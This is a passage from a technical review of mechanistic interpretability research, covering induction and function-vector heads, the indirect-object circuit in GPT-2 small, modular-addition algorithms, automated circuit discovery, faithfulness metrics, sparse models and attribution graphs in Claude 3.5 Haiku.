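On the letter tasks, blocking the pattern did over 80% as much damage as ablating the heads, which is strong evidence that the heads matter because of where induction makes them attend. On the word pairs it did only 57% as much, so the heads seem to contribute something else there. Crosbie and Shutova say in a footnote that they identified their heads only by behaviour. They got a causal result about one part of the pathway in an 8-billion-parameter model without knowing how the heads came to attend as they did.

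Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by also considering a second kind of head, the *function-vector head*, which produces a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert the average into the model as it processes prompts with scrambled answers. If the model then tends to answer correctly, the head's output represents the task.

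In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores hardly overlapped with the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so ablating induction heads is likely to remove some function-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time sparing the top 2% of the other kind, and tested the models on 19 few-shot language tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it considerably, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

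They also repeated the measurement that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. This reversed the result for models above 345 million parameters, where induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from using "in-context learning" for two different behaviours. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two and deliberately chose the loss measure, but many later readers took their results to be about few-shot learning.

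The two-head mechanism still explains how a small model completes "ABABA", but these findings count against inferring from it what drives a much broader behaviour in a much larger model. An end-to-end explanation of "ABABA" would not have prevented that mistake, because it would still have covered only a narrow behaviour in a small model. Researchers found the mistake by measuring the broader behaviour and controlling for the other kind of head.

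Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but they never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism that later replaces it. If so, induction heads could be important to how few-shot learning develops but contribute little to it in the finished model.

How much a model relies on induction also depends on how it was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with *grown* models, which gain layers during training, and *looped* models, which run the same layers more than once. When the researchers ablated induction heads or function-vector heads, they again spared the top 2% of the other kind. Ablating larger fractions of induction heads reduced few-shot performance and later-token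 prediction more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three.

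## Circuits for whole tasks in small models

The induction circuit continues a pattern of repeated tokens. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for a task from ordinary language, and they described the result as an end-to-end explanation. The task, called *indirect object identification* (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary".

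They set out to explain the model's preference between two names. They built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. But it gave that name an average probability of only 49%, since the sentence could also continue with a word like "the" or "her". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) counts correct answers instead and reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small. An explanation of the preference could therefore be complete without explaining why the model produces a name at all.

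### From two names to one answer

Wang and colleagues worked back from the logits with a method they call *path patching*. To test whether a head influences some later component, they ran the model on the original sentence but gave that component the output the head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the connection mattered. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. In the order of the sentence, the main route runs as follows:

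1. At "went", *previous-token heads* record that the token before was "John".
2. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and write down its position. *Induction heads* attend to "went", which they find through the previous-token heads, and their output also indicates where the first "John" was.
3. At "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John", collect this information and add it to the queries of the name-mover heads. This steers the name movers away from "John".
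4. Also at "to", three *name-mover heads* attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

Two *negative name-mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to, the opposite of what the name movers do. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads keep the model from being overconfident. Eight *backup name-mover heads* take over the copying if a researcher disables the name movers.

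The evidence is much better for some of these links than for others.

| Link | Evidence | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers raise the logit of "Mary" | On average 59% of their attention goes to the right name; they pass a copying test over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head | Little |
| S-inhibition heads steer the name movers | Patching them shifts attention from "Mary" to the first "John"; the name and its position account for the whole average effect | Why they attend to the second "John" |
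| Duplicate-token heads signal a repeated name | They also attend to earlier copies of a token in random text | How their weights detect the repeat |
| Induction heads signal a repeated name | Altering the position signal from these and the duplicate-token heads has at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads | How they produce a position |
| MLPs contribute something | The model fails if one removes every MLP after the first | What they contribute |

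The induction heads are a surprise, because knowing what they do in another setting didn't tell Wang and colleagues what they do in this circuit. In the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, an induction head at the second "John" would attend to "went" and promote it as the next word. In this circuit, later heads use the induction head's output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works.

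The circuit covers nearly the whole path from the names to the logits, but at several points Wang and colleagues know only which heads matter. Machamer and colleagues would probably call it a mechanism sketch because of these black boxes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, which many later researchers adopted or adapted. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. $F(C)$ is the resulting average logit difference, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in a set $K$.

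- *Faithfulness:* $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- *Completeness:* $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K \subseteq C$, so that the circuit and the model still agree when they lose the same heads.
- *Minimality:* for every head $v$ in the circuit there should be some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so that no head is there for nothing.

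The backup heads show why faithfulness isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started to copy the name. A circuit without these backups could match the intact model but fail completely when the name movers are disabled, even though the full model still works. This kind of completeness concerns missing components and differs from full span, because a circuit can run from input to output and still leave out a second route that does the same job.

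The IOI circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's preference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original size. The circuit did worst on completeness. It still performed similarly to the model when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes from both. But when they searched for the most damaging set one head at a time, they found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full preference. They couldn't interpret most of these sets.

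They also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, but removing random heads showed that it was incomplete.

The explanation did yield a prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. On these prompts the model rated the wrong name more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the model does on them.

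### Addition around a circle

A network with only one job is easier to explain. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the total wraps around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so the behaviour to be explained can be everything the network does.

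The network turned out to treat addition as rotation. A number $a$ becomes a point on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the *frequency* $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of their angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $\alpha+\beta = w_k(a+b)$:
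$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$
3. For each possible answer $c$, with its own angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the output weights compute
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$
and add up the results for several frequencies.

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would leave very little margin, since at $k = 14$ an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

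Nanda and colleagues found much of this directly in the weights. The embedding matrix consists almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the rest of the network uses five of them. The matrix that maps the MLP's neurons to the logits is a sum of ten parts, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, plus a remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each part uses the neurons' activations along one direction, and the formulas for $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explain 93–98% of the variance along these directions.

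They then replaced or removed parts of the computation. A network that guessed at random would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that the algorithm needs | $0.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
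| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The network does slightly better than the full network when it has only the parts included in the explanation, and worse than random guessing when those parts are removed. Few explanations of a trained network have passed such strict tests.

The middle step has the weakest support. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' activations. This is good evidence about what the neurons compute, but less direct evidence about how the weights make them compute it. The remaining 79 neurons don't fit the formulas as well. Palumbo and colleagues found that an explanation of such a network could fail or succeed depending on how strictly they compared its intermediate values.

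Even so, the explanation let Nanda and colleagues detect learning that they could not have seen in the network's answers. Networks trained on this task first memorise their training examples and only much later start to answer new ones correctly, a delay called *grokking*. By tracking the five frequencies during training, they found that the network built the trigonometric algorithm gradually between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while its loss on new examples hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

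### A different algorithm for the same sum

A similar network can add in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed, both trained to add modulo 59. Both placed numbers on circles. The standard network added the angles, a method Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock*. The other averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and computed the answer from the direction of that point, a method they call the *Pizza*.

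The two algorithms predict different logits for an answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the averaged point from the centre. If $a$ and $b$ lie opposite each other, this distance is zero and the averaged point has no direction. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs of numbers lie opposite each other. The fixed-attention network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

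When Zhong and colleagues restricted this network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. Someone who saw circles in the embedding and a rough fit at the output could easily have reported the wrong algorithm.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms start from the same circles and end by scoring answers with the same cosine, but they differ in the step between. An explanation that covered only the two ends would not distinguish them, which is one of the better arguments for explaining every link. Even a complete explanation may not generalize, since a correct account of one network was wrong about another with almost the same architecture and the same task.

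*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits, and that simple MLPs use many more frequencies than transformers do. But periodic features and trigonometric identities keep appearing. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image-generating model that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

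### Finding the route by machine

These explanations took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the part in which researchers patch one connection after another to see which ones matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs a set of prompts that show the behaviour, a matching set of altered prompts that don't, and a threshold $\tau$. It treats the model as a graph $G$ of heads and MLPs and begins with a candidate circuit $H$ that contains every edge. Then it works from the output back towards the input:

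1. Take an edge that leads into the current node, and replace what it carries with what it carries on the altered prompt. Call the circuit without this edge $H_{\text{new}}$.
2. Measure how much further the circuit's predictions have moved from the model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. Delete the edge for good if
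$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$
4. Continue until every node has had its turn.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

A successful search is almost guaranteed to leave a route from input to output. Edges survive only if they affect the output, and they can affect it only by carrying some difference between the two prompts, which must have come from the input. But the result is a list of connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, calls what remains a "clean, logical, and interpretable circuit". Conmy and colleagues claim less. They write that researchers can form and test hypotheses about what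 each node does *after* isolating the circuit, and they leave that work to people. Other researchers had already done it for the 68 edges, but ACDC by itself can find a complete route from input to output without anyone learning what the model computes along it.

ACDC also missed the negative heads in the IOI circuit when it optimised the logit difference, because removing them increases that difference. With Kullback–Leibler divergence as the metric, it found them only at a very low threshold. The results also changed with the choice of altered prompts and metric.

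Using AI systems to interpret models raises a different problem, because these systems have already learned about published circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads in the IOI circuit, though it wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery. An agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may just be remembering it.

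### What a circuit's score depends on

The 87% score for the IOI circuit depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes. They removed edges instead of whole heads, used activations from a single altered prompt instead of averages, or made replacements at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%, where it preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

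The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first and got much higher scores. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

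A test on two tiny transformers helps explain why. Programmers had compiled these models from known programs, so the right circuits should have been certain, yet ACDC and two rival algorithms had seemed to do badly on them. In one model, a particular edge carries only the positions of the tokens. These are the same in both prompts, so swapping in activations from the altered prompt changes nothing and the edge looks useless. Setting it to zero destroys the information and breaks the model. The supposedly correct circuits were based on setting edges to zero, while the algorithms swapped activations. When Miller and colleagues used the same method for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

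They conclude that the method of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it isolates the choice of name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so a circuit that still works must include the components that lead the model to produce a name. Anyone who says that an explanation covers the whole path therefore has to state which inputs it covers and what the ablation holds fixed.

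Researchers have since tried to standardise these tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. They define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. They score a method on a series of circuits $C_k$ that keep a fraction $k$ of the edges:

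$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR is higher when a method finds components that help the model with the task. CMD measures how far the circuits depart from the model in either direction, so 0 is best.

The strongest methods in this comparison no longer patch edges one at a time. They estimate the effect of every edge at once from gradients:

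$$\Delta m \approx (z' - z) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z},$$

where $z$ is what an edge normally carries and $z'$ is what it carries on the altered prompt. The best version averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. It had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 0.75 for random circuits, but 0.22 on the hardest science questions in Llama-3.1. Exact patching did very well on GPT-2 small and badly on a newer model, Qwen-2.5. It estimates the effect of each edge separately, and this may not predict what happens when many edges go at once.

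A method can do well on these scores without finding a circuit small enough to study, because $k$ runs from 0 to 1 and circuits that keep more than a tenth of the edges make up nine-tenths of the integral. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only three teams worked on circuit discovery. One combined several methods and raised the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, which means that, on average across sizes, its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does. Another scored entire paths from the input embeddings to the logits, the approach that most closely matches the wording of the End-to-end definition. It worked well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen-2.5.

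MIB's results on arithmetic in Llama-3.1 show that methods can find a circuit almost perfectly without explaining what it does. The best circuits had a CMD of 0.00. In a separate track for locating particular concepts inside a model, Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried 1, a variable that a person would expect to find in addition. When they swapped this variable using distributed alignment search, the model gave the predicted answer at most 65% of the time, even at the best layer, so the schoolbook account of what passes along the circuit's connections is often wrong.

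### Models built to have readable circuits

Another approach is to train a model to have simple circuits. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

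They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target when every other node was fixed at its average activation. Each node is a single neuron or a single channel within an attention head or the residual stream, and each edge is a single weight. At the same overall quality, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, *dense* models.

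The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and one can follow all of it:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
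3. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This account goes from tokens to logits at the level of single weights, and Gao and colleagues say what each step does. For the choice between two quotation marks, it meets the end-to-end definition about as well as any account of a model trained on real text. But the behaviour is very narrow, and the circuit explains only which mark the model outputs, not how the model determines that the string should end.

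Gao and colleagues found that each circuit could do its task when they ablated the rest of the model, and that the model did much worse when they ablated only the circuit. They ablated by replacing activations with averages, which they regard as an imperfect test, and they think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

A second circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Because the circuit relies on an average, the model should make mistakes when unmatched brackets in an earlier comment raise it or a very long list dilutes it. Both predictions were correct, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This demonstrates understanding better than the extra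 sentence about Mary does, because the failures follow from a specific and rather odd detail of the mechanism.

The short description of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that also take part. Gao and colleagues are "confident" about the string circuit, "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit, and say only that they "believe" their account of a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. They chose these three circuits for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day.

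Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build or fully interpret a frontier model this way, and they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even if the method scaled, circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous at this level of detail.

They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every layer. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to predict the other quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models share some usable structure, but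 they are far from explaining a complete pathway through the dense model.

Readable circuits also don't show what their weights do outside the task. The string circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time, because the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights were interpretable on their own, which offers some hope of explaining a sparse model without choosing a task first.

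## Tracing whole pathways in large language models

Weight-sparse training only helps with models trained that way from the start. To study large models that already exist, researchers at Anthropic train a more readable substitute for part of the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses such a substitute to draw *attribution graphs*, which follow one prediction from the tokens of a prompt, through features and their influences on one another, to the logit of the next token. The paper develops the method on an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

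An attribution graph runs from input to output by design, so it fits the wording of the end-to-end definition better than most work on large models. How much of that path it explains varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

### Building the graph

The substitute is a *cross-layer transcoder*, which imitates the model's MLPs. It has millions of units, but training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given token, and the active ones often correspond to something a person can name. Each unit, or feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations and the imitated MLP output are

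$$\mathbf{a}^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, \mathbf{x}^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'},$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ towards the real MLP output and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

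Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* that can run by itself, but small errors in early layers feed into later ones. On a varied set of prompts, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues had limited the set to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easiest cases. Even so, an explanation of the replacement model would describe a model that often predicts a different token from the original.

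They therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer and token position, an *error node* adds the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. If the MLP writes 10 along some direction and the transcoder writes 8, the error node adds the other 2. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. This *local replacement model* has exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt, but the match isn't evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes guarantee it. Error nodes also have no inputs, so nobody can trace their influence further back.

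With attention and normalisation fixed, features influence one another linearly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two features, through the residual stream and the fixed heads. A feature's value before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges, so a researcher can see how much each earlier feature, token and error contributed to it.

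Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. By default, it removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then label the remaining features and group those with the same role into *supernodes*. For example, on a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. They had the same role because the model was completing an acronym, for which only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough.

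The finished diagram describes the local replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test this hypothesis by changing the same features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might have gone through the same two steps in its layers, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

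In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin".

To test the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues set each group in turn to a negative multiple of its normal value in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

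| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas features activate Texas features | Shown | Inhibiting Dallas weakens Texas |
| "Capital" features activate "say a capital" | Shown | Inhibiting "capital" weakens "say a capital" and leaves Texas largely unchanged |
| The state determines which capital Haiku names | Shown | Swapping Texas for California gives "Sacramento" |
| Each group means what its label says | Assumed | People chose the labels and groups by hand, though before they ran the interventions |
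| The groups act on one another by the routes in the graph | Assumed | The routes belong to the replacement model, and the tests change whole groups at once |
| Heads carry the relevant information to the last token | Missing | The graph takes attention patterns as given |
| Error nodes add to some features | Missing | Error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation |

The claim that the interventions have shown the links between groups needs some qualification. They hold features at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on Haiku's answers, such as "Sacramento".

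*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also concludes that the two-step route coexists with "shortcut" reasoning. Replacing the Texas features with California ones shows that the state features can override the shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes to "Austin". This matters only if the end-to-end definition requires explaining every important pathway rather than just one.

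The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the graph clearly failed to explain why Haiku refused a request for malware. The request was written in scrambled spelling, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph therefore showed features related to refusal but not what in the request had activated them.

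### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a study of how to divide active features between layers, defines the scores as follows:

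- The *completeness score* takes the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes. It averages these shares over all nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the target logit.
- The *replacement score* is the fraction of the influence on the target logit that runs all the way from the tokens without passing through an error node.

Suppose the path from tokens to logit has three links, and at each link 10% of the influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. A graph can therefore score well link by link while a good part of the output has no traceable origin. (The completeness score is unrelated to the completeness criterion for circuits.)

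| Graphs | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt, cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, same prompt, separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *CLT-Forge*, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, lowest completeness of four types | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The rows come from different models and prompts, so only the two from Ameisen and colleagues are directly comparable. In their example, the cross-layer transcoder has almost the same completeness score as separate transcoders but a much higher replacement score. Shorter paths probably explain the difference, because error nodes can contribute at every step. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

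The figures in the third row come from *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library that makes the method available outside Anthropic. Its developers trained a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using eight H100 chips. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, describes further replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

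A high score doesn't mean that anyone understands the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons and notes that keeping all of them gives a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error nodes because it contains everything the MLPs compute, but, like a record of every calculation in the network, it doesn't explain much. The scores are useful mainly for comparing graphs that people find about equally readable.

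Pruning makes graphs easier to read but lowers their completeness score. For one acronym prompt, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The published diagrams are simpler still, with only a handful of supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features indicating that the prompt is a math problem.

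Neither score measures whether the original model works in the same way as its replacement. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to both. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. For individual pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. An attribution graph is therefore a good guide to which features affect which, but its long chains are less reliable than its short ones.

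Short chains can also mislead. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built from separate transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1, which made the graph easier to read. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the merged graph can't show. If these features reinforce each other in the original model too, the merged graph gets the causal structure wrong, even though it still runs from input to output.

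### Why a head attends where it does

Fixing the attention patterns makes edges simple to calculate, but it omits the step that makes induction work. Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, strong edges run from features on the earlier "Sally" to the logit of "Sally". The graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because the word had appeared before.

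An induction head attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The graph traces what the heads write (the OV matrices) but treats where they attend (the QK matrices) as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier methods could explain this step in tiny models, so their graph might count as "a kind of regression". The gap is also easy to miss, because the edges are unbroken and only error nodes lower the two scores. Influence that passes through a head with fixed attention counts as explained.

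Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover much of the missing step. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features with directions $\mathbf{v}_i$. If the activations are $a_i$ at the attending position $q$ and $b_j$ at the attended position $k$, the head's attention score before the softmax becomes

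$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \mathbf{v}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues call this *QK attribution*. They also work out which heads carried each edge in the graph. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they let each edge cross only one layer. This means giving up linear influences through the MLPs, so an attribution may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

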